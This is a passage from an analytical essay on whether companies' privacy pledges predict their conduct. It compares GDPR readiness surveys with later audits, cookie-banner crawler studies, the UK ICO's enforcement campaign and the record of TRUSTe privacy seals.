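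The 85% and 78% figures come from the same survey, reported in Capgemini's *Seizing the GDPR Advantage* (2018). One question asked how much longer the company needed to be completely ready. Only 15% answered less than three months, and the other 85% became the headline figure. Another question asked executives to choose from four descriptions of their company's progress. About 12% chose "completely compliant" and 39% "largely compliant". A further 28% said they were lagging but working hard to be ready in time, and 22% expected to be only partially compliant. The 78% appears to combine the first three groups, so it includes companies that described themselves as behind.

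The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pooled 12 surveys with 10,247 respondents, conducted between September 2016 and July 2018. About 41% of respondents said their organizations were or would be fully compliant by the deadline, 32% expected to be somewhat compliant by then and fully compliant later, and 18% did not know. More than half of the respondents came from a single survey, so the average is less broadly based than the number of surveys implies, but it still suggests that 78% was unusually high.

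### How far the forecasts missed

A month after the deadline, 20% of companies in the US, the UK and the rest of the EU believed they complied, 53% were still working on it and 27% had not started, according to TrustArc's *20% of Companies Report Being GDPR Compliant Post May 25 Deadline* (2018). In a new Capgemini survey in June 2019, 28% of companies said they complied and another 30% said they were close. That September, IAPP's *Only 9% of Privacy Pros Report Full Compliance with GDPR, Research Finds* (2019) gave results from a survey of 370 privacy professionals, conducted with the accounting firm EY. In that survey, 9% reported full compliance and another 36% called their firms very compliant.

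Capgemini's two surveys give very different results for the accuracy of companies' forecasts, depending on which figures are compared. One comparison suggests the forecasts were very inaccurate. Capgemini said 78% of companies had expected to comply, but only 28% reported complying in June 2019, 13 months after the deadline. Even if all the companies that complied had expected to, only 36% of the forecasts (28 of 78) had come true by then.

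| What executives said in spring 2018 | Share | What executives said in June 2019 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would comply by May 2018, as Capgemini later counted it | 78% | Compliant | 28% |
| Would be completely ready within 12 months | 92% | Compliant | 28% |
| Largely or completely compliant | about 50% | Compliant or close to it | 58% |

The middle row is the fairest test of whether companies finished when they said they would, and it shows the largest shortfall. Most of these executives had said they would need more than three months, so their forecast already included missing the deadline. The last row shows no shortfall, although companies had an extra year. The 15% who expected to be completely ready within three months also looks reasonable compared with TrustArc's 20%.

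Executives' rough descriptions of their companies' progress were therefore about right, but their estimates of when the work would be complete were badly wrong. This fits the theory of cheap talk, in which a vague claim such as "mostly ready" can be more credible than a precise one.

### Whether the confident groups did better

Poorly calibrated forecasts can still distinguish firms that will comply from firms that won't. Capgemini did not publish results for individual companies, but its 2019 report gives the forecast and later compliance rates for eight countries and six sectors.

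| Country | Expected to comply (2018) | Compliant (2019) | Sector | Expected to comply (2018) | Compliant (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 83% | 35% | Banking | 83% | 35% |
| UK | 83% | 33% | Retail | 81% | 34% |
| Germany | 79% | 33% | Utilities | 79% | 31% |
| Netherlands | 81% | 31% | Public services | 75% | 24% |
| France | 67% | 28% | Telecom | 78% | 23% |
| Spain | 78% | 21% | Insurance | 76% | 23% |
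| Italy | 82% | 21% | | | |
| Sweden | 70% | 18% | | | |

The two columns correlate at 0.45 across countries and 0.90 across sectors, where 1 would mean that the later shares rose in perfect step with the forecasts and 0 that they were unrelated. At face value, the sector correlation is strong. Ranking the sectors by their forecasts, regardless of the forecasts' level, would have identified the three that later reported the most compliance.

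Neither correlation is reliable. With only eight countries, a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. Removing Sweden lowers the correlation to 0.20, and removing Italy instead raises it to 0.63. For the six sectors, the range is about 0.3 to 0.99, which excludes zero, but the forecasts differ little, from 75% to 83%. Some groups in the 2018 survey had only about 80 respondents, which gives their shares a margin of error of roughly nine points, so sampling noise alone could produce differences as large as those between the forecasts.

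The correlation depends as much on the survey question as on the groups compared. If the forecast uses a stricter measure, the share of executives who called their companies largely or completely compliant in 2018, the correlation rises to about 0.7 across countries and falls to between 0.4 and 0.5 across sectors. Banks ranked highest on the looser measure but near the bottom on the stricter one.

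The rankings also differ from those in other surveys. Financial services ranked first for readiness in the McDermott-Ponemon survey, according to a summary published by the IAPP, while retail and industrial manufacturing were among the lowest. Manufacturing and retail ranked highest on Capgemini's stricter measure, taken only weeks later. American companies came first in both of Capgemini's surveys but last in TrustArc's, where 12% reported compliance, compared with 27% in the EU outside the UK.

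Even a strong correlation between groups would be weak evidence about individual firms. Executives in some countries may answer every survey more positively than executives in others, which would raise reported readiness and reported compliance together without any difference in conduct. The data are consistent with readiness answers partly distinguishing firms that later complied from those that didn't, but they don't establish it.

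### What the surveys cannot show

None of these surveys followed the same companies from forecast to outcome. Capgemini's second sample added companies based in India and Norway, and covered healthcare and consumer products but no longer manufacturing or car making. TrustArc and the IAPP surveyed different people from Capgemini. The gap between 78% and 28% might therefore partly reflect who answered. No likelihood ratio can be calculated, because nobody knows how often the companies that complied had forecast it.

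Companies also graded themselves both times. Capgemini's *Championing Data Protection and Privacy Report* (2019) states in a footnote that "compliance" means whatever the companies reported. The IAPP also found that no two of its 12 surveys used the same questions or answer categories, and it had to sort 28 different answers about timing into four groups and a "don't know". A respondent who would have chosen "very compliant" may choose "compliant" if the first option isn't offered, which could account for much of the difference between the IAPP's 9% and Capgemini's 28%.

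Capgemini, TrustArc and McDermott Will & Emery, which sponsored the surveys, all sell help with compliance. Reports of poor readiness can bring them business, so they have a reason to stress low figures both before and after the deadline. That motive doesn't explain why Capgemini's figure fell, but it may explain why Capgemini chose the most dramatic comparison available.

The surveys' results differ even on how many firms had been fined. In the IAPP's 2019 survey, 2% of respondents said their companies had paid a fine, while Capgemini wrote that more than 20% of firms reported fines from the German and British regulators. It is much easier to establish whether a company has paid a fine than whether it complies with the GDPR, so this tenfold difference is a reason to treat the surveys' answers about compliance with caution.

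### What companies did when outsiders checked

Two research teams measured conduct directly, one by writing to companies and the other by visiting their websites.

Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann (2020), in *How do app vendors respond to subject access requests?*, tested whether app vendors honoured users' right to see their own data. Posing as ordinary users of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany, they asked the vendors for the data held on them in 2015, 2018 and 2019. They counted a reply as acceptable if the vendor sent the data or credibly explained that it no longer held any. The share of acceptable replies rose from 15% in 2015 to 53% in 2018, when the GDPR took effect. By 2019 it had fallen to 41%, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Computer Scientists on Undercover Mission* (2020). Herrmann said they had expected a positive trend after the GDPR's introduction.

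The rise from 2015 to 2018 is hard to interpret because the wording of the requests changed. Help Net Security's *The state of GDPR compliance in the mobile app space* explains that the first request was informal, while the later two cited the law and warned that the sender would complain to a regulator if the vendor did not reply. The researchers thought that both the new law and the sterner letter had an effect but could not separate them. The decline from 2018 to 2019 is the more reliable finding because the letters in both years cited the law and included the warning.

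Some vendors appear to have ignored the requests deliberately. In each round, 19% to 26% were unreachable or did not reply. The researchers wrote again to the silent vendors from the first and third rounds under another false name, this time offering to promote the app on a blog or YouTube channel. This time 31% of the first-round vendors and 22% of the third-round vendors answered, many within hours. Between 7% and 13% of replies contained deceptive or misleading statements. Others were merely careless. About three quarters of vendors did not check who was asking, and one sent the researchers another person's sensitive data.

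Other tests of individual rights also found low compliance:

- Of 38 companies that track people online, 21 disclosed information in time and only 13 sent a copy of the data, according to the *Study on Subject Data Access in Online Advertising After the GDPR*.
- Syrmoudis, Mager and Grossklags (2024) asked 129 online services for data in a form that users could take elsewhere, and repeated the request over three years. Only 16% provided a compliant export every year.
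- In noyb's *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026), the privacy campaign group counted satisfactory replies to 16.5% of 121 access requests since 2018. These requests came from the group's own legal cases, many of them against big technology companies, so they are not a fair sample.

A company must answer access requests to comply with the GDPR, but it has other duties too. At most 41% of those app vendors were therefore fully compliant in 2019. Nobody recorded what the vendors had forecast, so the figure is evidence about how many complied overall, not about whether those confident of complying did better.

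Johnson and colleagues followed more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018. Websites embed services from outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos, and many of these vendors collect personal data. The researchers' software opened each site as if from France and recorded every vendor the browser contacted. Sites used an average of 14.5 vendors two days before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a drop of about 15%. Three quarters of that drop came within days of the deadline, so most sites had waited until the last moment. By the end of the year, the average had returned to its starting level.

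The rebound in vendors does not prove that sites went back to breaking the law, because a site may lawfully use many vendors if its visitors agree (the next section covers how sites ask them). But the researchers' software never gave consent, and Irish and Dutch regulators regard contacting such vendors before a visitor consents as a breach. The industry was also growing, by about 6% in the year before the deadline, and the researchers had no clean comparison group because the law affected sites outside Europe too. Without the GDPR, the average at the end of 2018 might have been about 15 vendors. Johnson and colleagues therefore trust the sudden drop more than the slow recovery.

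The recovery was weakest in online advertising, the part of the industry that regulators criticized most. Sites cut their advertising vendors by 24% in the first week and still used 6% fewer at the end of the year. Sites with a small share of European visitors also cut more vendors than sites with a large share. The researchers suspect this is because fines depend on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors risked a large fine for little gain if it served them as before. Both patterns suggest that websites were responding to the risk of a penalty, although regulators imposed no fines in this industry until the end of 2020.

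### Why so many companies fell short of their forecasts

Capgemini preferred over-optimism as the explanation. Its head of data services called executives "over-ambitious", while companies blamed old computer systems (38%), the complexity of the requirements (36%) and the cost (33%). The strongest evidence for over-optimism comes from after the deadline. In the summer of 2018, TrustArc's respondents knew that most companies had just missed a deadline they had two years to prepare for. Yet 74% expected to comply by the end of that year and 93% by the end of 2019. In June 2019 Capgemini found that 28% of companies were compliant. People who underestimate how long a task will take tend to do so again, and these forecasts look no better informed than those made before the deadline.

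But if companies had only been over-optimistic, they should have complied late, just as Buehler and colleagues' students finished late. Self-reported compliance rose a little at most, from 20% in 2018 to 28% in 2019 in different samples, and the app vendors' replies got worse after the deadline, which over-optimism can't explain.

The surveys offer little evidence that executives knowingly overstated their companies' readiness to look good. No customer or regulator would see an individual answer, and 85% of Capgemini's respondents did not claim that they would be completely ready within three months. Veritas (2017), a data-management company, surveyed 900 business decision makers more than a year before the deadline, and 31% said their organizations already met the law's main requirements. Many of that 31% also described obvious failings. Half said former employees could still access internal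 data, and 61% said it would be difficult to identify and report a breach within 72 hours. Veritas judged that only 2% of the organizations reported as ready actually complied.

Veritas launched compliance products alongside the survey, so it had reason to apply a strict test of compliance, and a firm that finds a task difficult may still manage it. Even so, respondents trying to make their employers look good would be unlikely to admit that former staff could still read company files. They seem not to have known what the law required. Public pledges to customers differ because a company gains from overstating its compliance, but none of these surveys measured such pledges.

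That leaves the possibility that the standard looked harder once companies learned it. Thomson Reuters' *GDPR+1 Year* (2019) compared surveys of data privacy professionals in nine countries from 2017 and December 2018. The share who said they were failing to meet the GDPR and other privacy laws rose from 44% to 48% overall, and from 18% to 49% in Germany. German companies are unlikely to have become that much more careless in about a year, so much of the rise probably came from companies judging themselves more strictly. A third of all respondents said the GDPR had been harder than expected, and 20% said it had been easier. In the United States, however, the share who said they were failing fell from 64% to 42%.

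A rising standard also accounts for the odd pattern in Capgemini's data. About the same share of companies called themselves largely or completely compliant in 2018 as called themselves compliant or close to it in 2019, but forecasts of complete readiness were badly wrong. A manager at the telecom company Telia told Capgemini that the GDPR is "not something you will ever be done with", and many companies may have done roughly the work they had planned, then found there was more to do. If so, part of the 50-point gap reflects a change in what executives meant by "compliant", and their companies' conduct changed less than it would appear from the figures.

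Most of the shortfall in the surveys probably arose because firms understood the standard late and were too optimistic about the remaining work. That does not explain why some vendors answer promotional offers but ignore legal requests. Those vendors seem instead to have policies that they don't follow in practice. Organizations were quick to appoint data protection officers, but not to answer people's requests reliably. The IAPP estimated that about 500,000 organizations had registered officers within a year of the deadline, far more than expected. Nearly three quarters of the organizations in its 2019 survey had appointed one, some without any legal duty to do so.

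### The forecast for California

Capgemini's 2019 survey also covered the California Consumer Privacy Act, which was due to take effect on January 1, 2020. Of the companies subject to the act, 70% said they already complied or would by then, and the other 30% expected to comply only partially. In the same survey, only 28% of companies said they complied with the GDPR, a year after its deadline. Capgemini warned that many companies might be over-optimistic again.

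There was some reason for confidence. Companies that had prepared for the GDPR had already done part of the work the California law required, and that law gave them 45 days to answer a request, compared with about 30 under the GDPR. But no later survey appears to have asked companies the same question, so the 70% forecast has not been checked against what happened. If it was inflated as much as the GDPR forecast, about a quarter of the companies would have been compliant a year later by their own assessment.

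## Cookie consent: what banners promise and what websites do

By putting a "Reject all" button on a cookie banner, a website's owner promises visitors that clicking it will stop the site from tracking them. Unlike executives' anonymous self-assessments in the GDPR readiness surveys, this promise is public, and anyone with a browser can check it within minutes. Researchers have checked it on tens of thousands of sites.

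### What the law requires

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser, which sends it back on later visits. Some keep a visitor logged in or save the contents of a shopping basket. Others hold an identifier that lets an analytics company count visitors or an advertising company recognize the same person on many sites.

The EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive let websites store cookies if visitors could opt out. A 2009 amendment required prior consent, except for cookies strictly necessary for a service the visitor has asked for. Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* that lawmakers were reacting in particular to music CDs from Sony BMG that secretly installed software on customers' computers. The rule therefore covers anything a company stores on a device or reads from it.

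Britain adopted the change by the EU's deadline of May 2011, but its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gave websites another year before it would enforce the rule. Websites across Europe were slow to comply. Leenes and Kosta found banners on only half of the 100 sites they examined for a 2015 study. Trevisan and colleagues found that 49% of nearly 36,000 sites set third-party tracking cookies before visitors had agreed, and that compliance hardly changed in a smaller group they followed for four years.

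The second transition came in 2018, when the GDPR's stricter definition of consent took effect. Visitors now had to make an active choice, so a pre-ticked box or continued browsing no longer counted as consent. Nouwens and colleagues argue that the law on tracking barely changed, because the EU's highest court later interpreted the old definition just as strictly. They think companies rushed to comply for fear of harsh penalties.

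Companies rushed to install cookie banners. *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Degeling and others that found a third more banners in May 2018 than in January. The vast majority of the banners offered either no choice or only a button to accept. This is the pattern that decoupling predicts.

Outsiders can easily test three of a website's duties. It must not store non-essential cookies before the visitor chooses, it must make refusing as easy as accepting, and it must obey a refusal. The French regulator fined Google €150 million for breaching the second duty, because visitors could accept with one click but had to go through the settings to refuse. Regulators still disagree on details. The French regulator counts closing a banner as a refusal, but the Swedish one does not. The Danish regulator objects to green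 "accept" buttons because they nudge people to agree.

### How a crawler tests a banner

Researchers usually test banners with a crawler, a program that visits websites automatically. The one that Bouhoula and colleagues built works as follows:

1. It opens a site in a browser with no stored cookies and looks for a banner, meaning an element on the page with a sentence about cookies.
2. It leaves the banner alone, visits several of the site's other pages, scrolls to the bottom of each and records the cookies.
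3. It clears the browser, loads the site again and clicks the button that a language model has identified as "reject". If the banner doesn't disappear, the crawler disregards that button.
4. It visits more pages and records the cookies again.
5. A second model sorts the cookies by purpose. The site fails if it has set at least two cookies for analytics or advertising.

The crawler repeats the test for accepting cookies, closing the banner and saving the default settings. A site fails only if the model finds at least two offending cookies, so one misjudged cookie is not enough. The researchers checked 500 sites by hand and confirmed the violation on 49 of the 54 sites that the crawler had flagged for ignoring a refusal. They stress that a regulator would still have to confirm each violation by hand before imposing a fine.

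### What the studies found

Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, studied banners that follow a standard written by IAB Europe, an advertising trade association. Under this standard, the banner's software writes the visitor's choice into a short code, which advertisers read to check for consent. The researchers found 1,426 sites with such banners and examined 560 by hand. They suspected at least one violation on 304 of those 560 sites (54%).

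Most of these violations were in the design of the banner. Of the 508 sites where users could refuse, 236 had pre-ticked options. Only 27 (5.3%) recorded full acceptance after the researchers refused, although another 34 recorded acceptance of some purposes.

Tracking could continue even when the visitor's choice was recorded correctly. On average, a page sent about 23 requests to known trackers before the visitor chose, 29 after a refusal and 40 after an acceptance. Visitors who refused were therefore tracked more than those who ignored the banner. Matte and colleagues suspect that some scripts run only after the visitor answers, whether yes or no.

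In 2020 Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined the consent banners on 680 popular British sites that bought them from one of five suppliers. Only 11.8% met three minimal requirements: consent had to be explicit, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no optional box could be pre-ticked. The researchers did not check which cookies the sites set.

Bouhoula and colleagues did check, on a much larger scale. Their crawler visited 85,443 of the most popular sites in 15 countries. It found a reject button on 16,231, and 65.4% of those still set analytics or advertising cookies after the crawler clicked it. Some companies claim a "legitimate interest" in tracking that doesn't depend on consent. European regulators reject that argument for cookies, and only 16.2% of the sites relied on it.

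*A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (2025) covers 254,148 sites in 31 countries, visited in August and September 2024. Two thirds had a banner, but only 15% of the banners met minimal design requirements. The rest failed mainly because they had no reject button on the first screen. The share of banners that met the requirements ranged from 3% in Slovenia to 28% in Spain, and was 21% in the UK.

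*Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe* (2025) describes a crawler called ConsentChk, which compares each cookie with the list that the site's consent software declares. The researchers tested 1,793 widely visited English-language sites from eight places, ten times each. When visited from Ireland, 96% of the sites had at least one violation. The most common was a cookie missing from the declared list, which visitors cannot refuse because the banner doesn't mention it. But about 43% of the cookies were ones the crawler had explicitly rejected. The same sites set almost 12 more cookies on average for visitors from the United States than for visitors from the EU. Website owners or their suppliers evidently adjust tracking to local law, even where they don't fully comply with it.

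### Why the failure rates differ so much

| Study | Sites | What a site had to get right | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matte and colleagues, 2019 | 560 with IAB-standard banners | Banner design and a correct record of the choice | 54% |
| Midas Nouwens and others, 2020 | 680 British sites with banners from five suppliers | Banner design | 88% |
| Bouhoula and colleagues, 2024 | 16,231 with a reject button | At most one tracking cookie after a refusal | 65% |
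| Nouwens and colleagues, 2025 | 169,901 with a banner | Banner design | 85% |
| ConsentChk, 2025 | 1,793 with a banner | Every cookie declared and every refusal obeyed | 96% |

The studies in the table applied different tests to different sites, so their results are not evidence that compliance got worse after 2019. Bouhoula and colleagues showed this by rerunning earlier work. Matte and colleagues had found that 5% of sites with IAB-standard banners recorded full acceptance after a refusal. Bouhoula and colleagues found that 82% of sites with such banners set tracking cookies after a refusal. The figures are four years apart, but most of the gap probably comes from what the researchers measured. The consent software usually recorded the refusal correctly, but the site tracked the visitor anyway.

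Results also depend on which sites are studied. The same crawler found that 55% of sites using the supplier Cookiebot ignored refusals, compared with 65% of all sites with a reject button and 82% of those following the IAB standard.

Much of the 96% is due to a strict test, which fails a site for a single error. Suppose a site sets 30 cookies and handles each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would still have a 96% chance of making at least one error. The pass rate for whole sites is therefore a poor measure of how badly a typical site fails.

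Comparisons over time are safest for features that several studies measured in similar ways. In most studies from 2020, fewer than 10% of banners had a reject button on the first screen, while Nouwens and colleagues found one on 45% in 2024. Among banners with tick boxes, the share with boxes already ticked fell from about half to 17%. There is less evidence on whether sites became better at obeying refusals. Among sites using Cookiebot, the share that ignored refusals fell from 66% to 55% in about two years. Banners have clearly improved, and sites' conduct may have improved somewhat.

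### Whether a better banner means better conduct

When Bouhoula and colleagues grouped sites by popularity, they found that better banners went with more tracking of people against their will. This is the opposite of what we would expect if banners were informative pledges.

| Popularity rank in the country | Tracks visitors but has no banner | Has "accept" but no "reject" button | Tracks visitors after a refusal |
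|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 24% | 55% | 70% |
| Up to 10,000 | 34% | 58% | 64% |
| Up to 100,000 | 49% | 64% | 56% |
| Up to 500,000 | 56% | 64% | 57% |

The most popular sites were the most likely to have a banner and a reject button, but also the most likely to track visitors who clicked it. Bouhoula and colleagues call this a "façade of compliance". A less damning explanation is that large sites carry more advertising, and so have more scripts that the consent tool can miss. Either way, a visitor who judged a site by its banner would be misled.

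The study's totals also give a rough likelihood ratio for having a banner at all. Of the 48,843 sites with a banner, 73% set tracking cookies before the visitor had made a choice, compared with 57% of the 36,600 sites without one. This means 45% of the sites that didn't track early had a banner, compared with 63% of those that did, a ratio of about 0.7. Seeing a banner should therefore slightly lower an observer's estimate of the chance that a site refrains from early tracking.

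Sites without a banner mostly don't need one, because they don't track anybody. The 64,828 sites that did use tracking cookies needed a banner to ask for the consent the law requires, but only 19% of those that had one waited for an answer before setting the cookies. These figures are approximate because the crawler missed some banners.

Spence's model may explain why the presence of a reject button reveals so little about a site's behavior. Nouwens and colleagues cite four experiments in which removing the button from the first screen raised the share of people who accepted by 13 to 30 percentage points. A site with a working reject button therefore loses some of its advertising data. A site loses much less with a button that does nothing, and most visitors cannot tell the difference. Only an inspection makes a fake button worse for the site than a working one.

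Many site owners may not know that their claim is false. Banners and tracking scripts are separate software, so someone has to configure the site to make the scripts wait for the visitor's answer. A marketing team can later add a script without noticing that it doesn't wait. Bouhoula and colleagues attribute the ignored refusals to a mixture of ignorance and malice, but crawl data cannot show which of the two is responsible.

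### The British regulator's campaign

Researchers had been publishing high failure rates for years, with little visible effect on most sites. In November 2023 the ICO wrote to 53 of the UK's 100 most visited websites, warning them of enforcement action over advertising cookies. It took the sites from Ipsos audience figures and used no scanning software in this first round, according to its reply to an information request (ICO, 2024). In January 2025 it announced that it had assessed the top 200 sites and raised concerns with 134, and that it would extend the review to the top 1,000 (ICO, 2025).

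The ICO checked whether each site stored non-essential advertising cookies before the visitor could choose, whether rejecting them was as easy as accepting them, and whether the site stored them without consent. The ICO (2025) published the results that December. Of the 1,000 sites, 415 had passed without intervention, 564 had failed at first but passed after the ICO contacted them, and 21 were still failing. The ICO first sent letters, then investigated where these had no effect. In 17 cases it issued a preliminary enforcement notice, a formal warning that it intends to order changes.

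The pass rate rose from 41.5% to 97.9%. Of the 585 sites that failed at first, 96% corrected the problem, at least 547 of them without a preliminary notice. By April 2026, the number passing had reached 992, according to the ICO's *Online tracking strategy update* (2026). The law firm Slaughter and May points out that the ICO achieved this without issuing fines.

The websites' owners had had plenty of time to follow the consent rule, which had been in force in Britain for more than a decade. Most changed their sites after receiving a letter, so a lack of technical ability can't have been the main obstacle. They had probably either not looked closely at their own sites or not expected anyone to enforce the rule. The public could test the claims in their banners, but this had not been enough to change their behavior while the only people doing so were researchers who could not impose a penalty.

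The ICO reviewed all 1,000 sites, however, so it had no comparison group. The spread of reject buttons across Europe suggests that some sites would have improved anyway. The 415 that passed without intervention may also include sites whose owners had read about the campaign and acted early, in which case 41.5% overstates how many would have complied without it. Some of the improvement may also have come from changes that banner suppliers made to their products.

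### Suppliers that changed the defaults

Nouwens and colleagues found that at least 67% of banners came from outside suppliers, and that the three largest, Usercentrics, CookieYes and OneTrust, provided more than a third of those. The supplier's choices greatly affect whether a banner meets the minimal design requirements. The share that did was 65% for the shop platform Shopify, 41% for OneTrust, 17% for Usercentrics, 8% for CookieYes and 4% for Osano.

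The researchers then estimated how much of the variation in compliance each factor could explain. The supplier accounted for 17.8%, whether the national regulator had issued guidance for 0.8%, and the site's popularity for 0.1%. A history of fines in the country had no detectable effect, but the researchers caution that no complete record of fines exists and that their result does not prove fines ineffective.

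These are correlations, and careful companies may choose better suppliers. Suppliers also let customers alter the design. Matte and colleagues quote marketing from 2019 in which OneTrust offered customizable banners to "maximize user opt-in", and they argue that supplier and website share responsibility for the resulting banner. Still, a supplier that adds a reject button to its standard template can change many sites at once, including those whose owners have never thought about the rule.

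As part of its campaign, the ICO negotiated with the suppliers behind the banners on nearly 80% of the UK's top 500 sites. It reported that the suppliers had made "significant changes" so that their default options complied. OneTrust and Usercentrics developed templates for the UK, and Sourcepoint and InMobi improved their existing ones. The ICO has not said how many of the 564 sites passed because of a new template and how many because their owners responded to a letter.

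When a supplier's template determines whether a cookie banner complies, the banner is better evidence about the supplier than about the company that displays it. A software update that nobody at the company decided on may bring the site into compliance or take it out. The banner is then a poor guide to how the company would treat a rule that no supplier had built into a product.

### The web agency's audit

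In March 2026 the British web development company ALT Agency published figures that seemed to contradict the ICO's. *The UK Website Health Check 2026* (2026) covers 200 well-known consumer sites, all of which had a banner. On 120 of them (60%), the agency found analytics or marketing cookies before it had interacted with the banner. The trade publication Decision Marketing contrasted this result with the ICO's claim of success under the headline *Most top UK websites still breaching cookie regulations*.

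| | ICO | ALT Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Top 1,000 in the UK, not named | 200 familiar brands, ten from each of 20 sectors |
| Time of test | Each site's latest test up to December 2025 | February 2026 |
| Cookies that counted | Advertising | Analytics and marketing |
| What it checked | Cookies before a choice, ease of refusing, cookies without consent | Cookies before a choice |
| Share that failed | 2.1% | 60% |

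Most of the gap could arise because the agency and the ICO counted different cookies. If all 200 of the agency's sites were among the ICO's 1,000 and none had changed since the ICO last tested them, at most 21 could have been setting advertising cookies early. At least 99 of the agency's 120 failures would then have involved only analytics cookies. That is plausible, because many sites use Google Analytics. But the agency also found Meta's advertising tracker running early, and its headline figure doesn't separate advertising cookies from analytics cookies.

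Some of the analytics cookies may have been legal. A recent change in British law lets websites set certain cookies for statistics without consent, as long as they clearly inform visitors and give them a simple way to object. Mondaq, a legal news service, stresses that sites relying on this exception still have obligations. The agency's report treats every analytics cookie set before consent as a violation and does not mention the exception.

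Differences between the samples probably also contributed. The agency chose sites partly for brand recognition, and some of the insurers and property companies it chose may fall outside the ICO's top 1,000. A few sites may also have stopped complying after passing. The ICO said it would keep testing so that sites did not "simply revert to their previously unlawful practices".

ALT Agency sells website maintenance and ends its report by offering to check readers' sites, so a high failure rate is good for its business. The companies behind the GDPR surveys had the same incentive. But the agency's test is simple, and the result is consistent with independent research. Bouhoula and colleagues found early tracking on 73% of European sites with a banner. The agency's comparisons between industries are less reliable because it tested only ten sites in each, so one site changes an industry's rate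 by ten percentage points.

The ICO also has an interest in the result, since it was reporting on whether it had met its own target. It has made that result impossible to verify. In April 2025 it refused to name the 1,000 sites or explain how it had chosen them, saying that disclosure could harm its continuing work (ICO, 2025). In March 2026, after announcing the results, it again withheld the dataset (ICO, 2026). ALT Agency, by contrast, offers its full data on request.

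The ICO's figure is reasonable evidence that sites it contacted stopped setting advertising cookies without consent, at least until their latest test. The tests left out analytics cookies and much of what the law requires, so the figure does not show that 99% of Britain's largest sites follow all the cookie rules. It also provides no evidence about the many smaller sites that never expected the ICO to write to them.

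The standard may soon change. In May 2026 the ICO (2026) advised the British government on which advertising purposes might no longer need consent. If ministers adopt such exceptions, some sites that would have failed in 2025 will pass without changing their practices.

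## Privacy seals, pollution programs and climate targets: pledgers compared with non-pledgers

Unlike the GDPR readiness surveys, voluntary privacy seals and pollution programs let researchers compare firms that pledged with similar firms that did not, using the same measures for both. Regulators seldom enforced these pledges, so the results mostly show how well a pledge predicts behavior when breaking it carries little penalty.

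### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

In the late 1990s TRUSTe and BBBOnLine began certifying websites that agreed to their privacy rules. Certified sites could display a seal, often on the page where customers registered or paid. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed such schemes in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked the seals against ratings of more than 500,000 popular sites by SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each site a new email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

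| | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones had a TRUSTe seal. That gives the seal a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, so a visitor who saw it had reason to trust the site less. The result held after Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site, and also among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

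The seal suffered from adverse selection. A privacy seal may help a dubious site a great deal but adds little for a well-known shop that customers already trust. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments, so the dubious site could qualify about as easily as the shop. The seal therefore did not meet Spence's condition that a signal be harder for the worse type to obtain.

TRUSTe also had little financial reason to be strict, because it collected fees from the sites it certified. According to Edelman, it had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change its practices.

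Sites would have no reason to pay for such a seal once visitors learned to ignore it, as they eventually should. Edelman suggests that visitors learned slowly, which let newcomers benefit from the founding members' good reputation. Old membership lists fit that account. SiteAdvisor rated none of the 28 members from January 1998 as untrustworthy, but 1.8% of the 1,467 members from January 2000 and 3.4% of the 1,554 from January 2006. The ratings were made after the dates of these lists, so the comparison assumes that sites did not change much. These figures also cover the whole membership, while the 5.4% covers only members on the list of popular sites.

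BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its seal had a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, but that figure is based on only three bad sites. The average failure rate would have produced about seven, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. The paper's table gives a negative coefficient for sites with forms or downloads, although Edelman writes that the advantage persists among them. Strict review was also hard to expand, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates when it closed the program to new applicants.

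TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. It also argued that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred toward distrust. Of four certified sites that Edelman had criticized by name, TRUSTe said two had left the program, one had appeared on its list by mistake and one would have to submit its software for review. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the departed sites, Maxmoolah, had held its certification for at least 13 months. SiteAdvisor had given Maxmoolah a single email address and received 485 messages a week.

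TRUSTe was right to question the measure, because its rules did not limit how many emails a site could send. A site could therefore fail SiteAdvisor's test without breaking any promise behind the seal. But an overly harsh rater would misjudge uncertified sites too, so harshness is a poor explanation for the gap between certified and uncertified sites. Edelman also cites LaRose and Rifon's comparison of 200 sites, which found that certified sites' privacy policies allowed more invasive data collection than those of other sites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

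TRUSTe made a pledge of its own, telling the public that it rechecked certified companies every year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case. The company, now called TrustArc, ran one of the GDPR surveys discussed earlier.

The seal hid what the company was doing at sites like Maxmoolah. It may have improved conduct at other sites, if TRUSTe really made every applicant change something, but visitors couldn't tell which kind of site they were on.

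### The promise to honor Do Not Track

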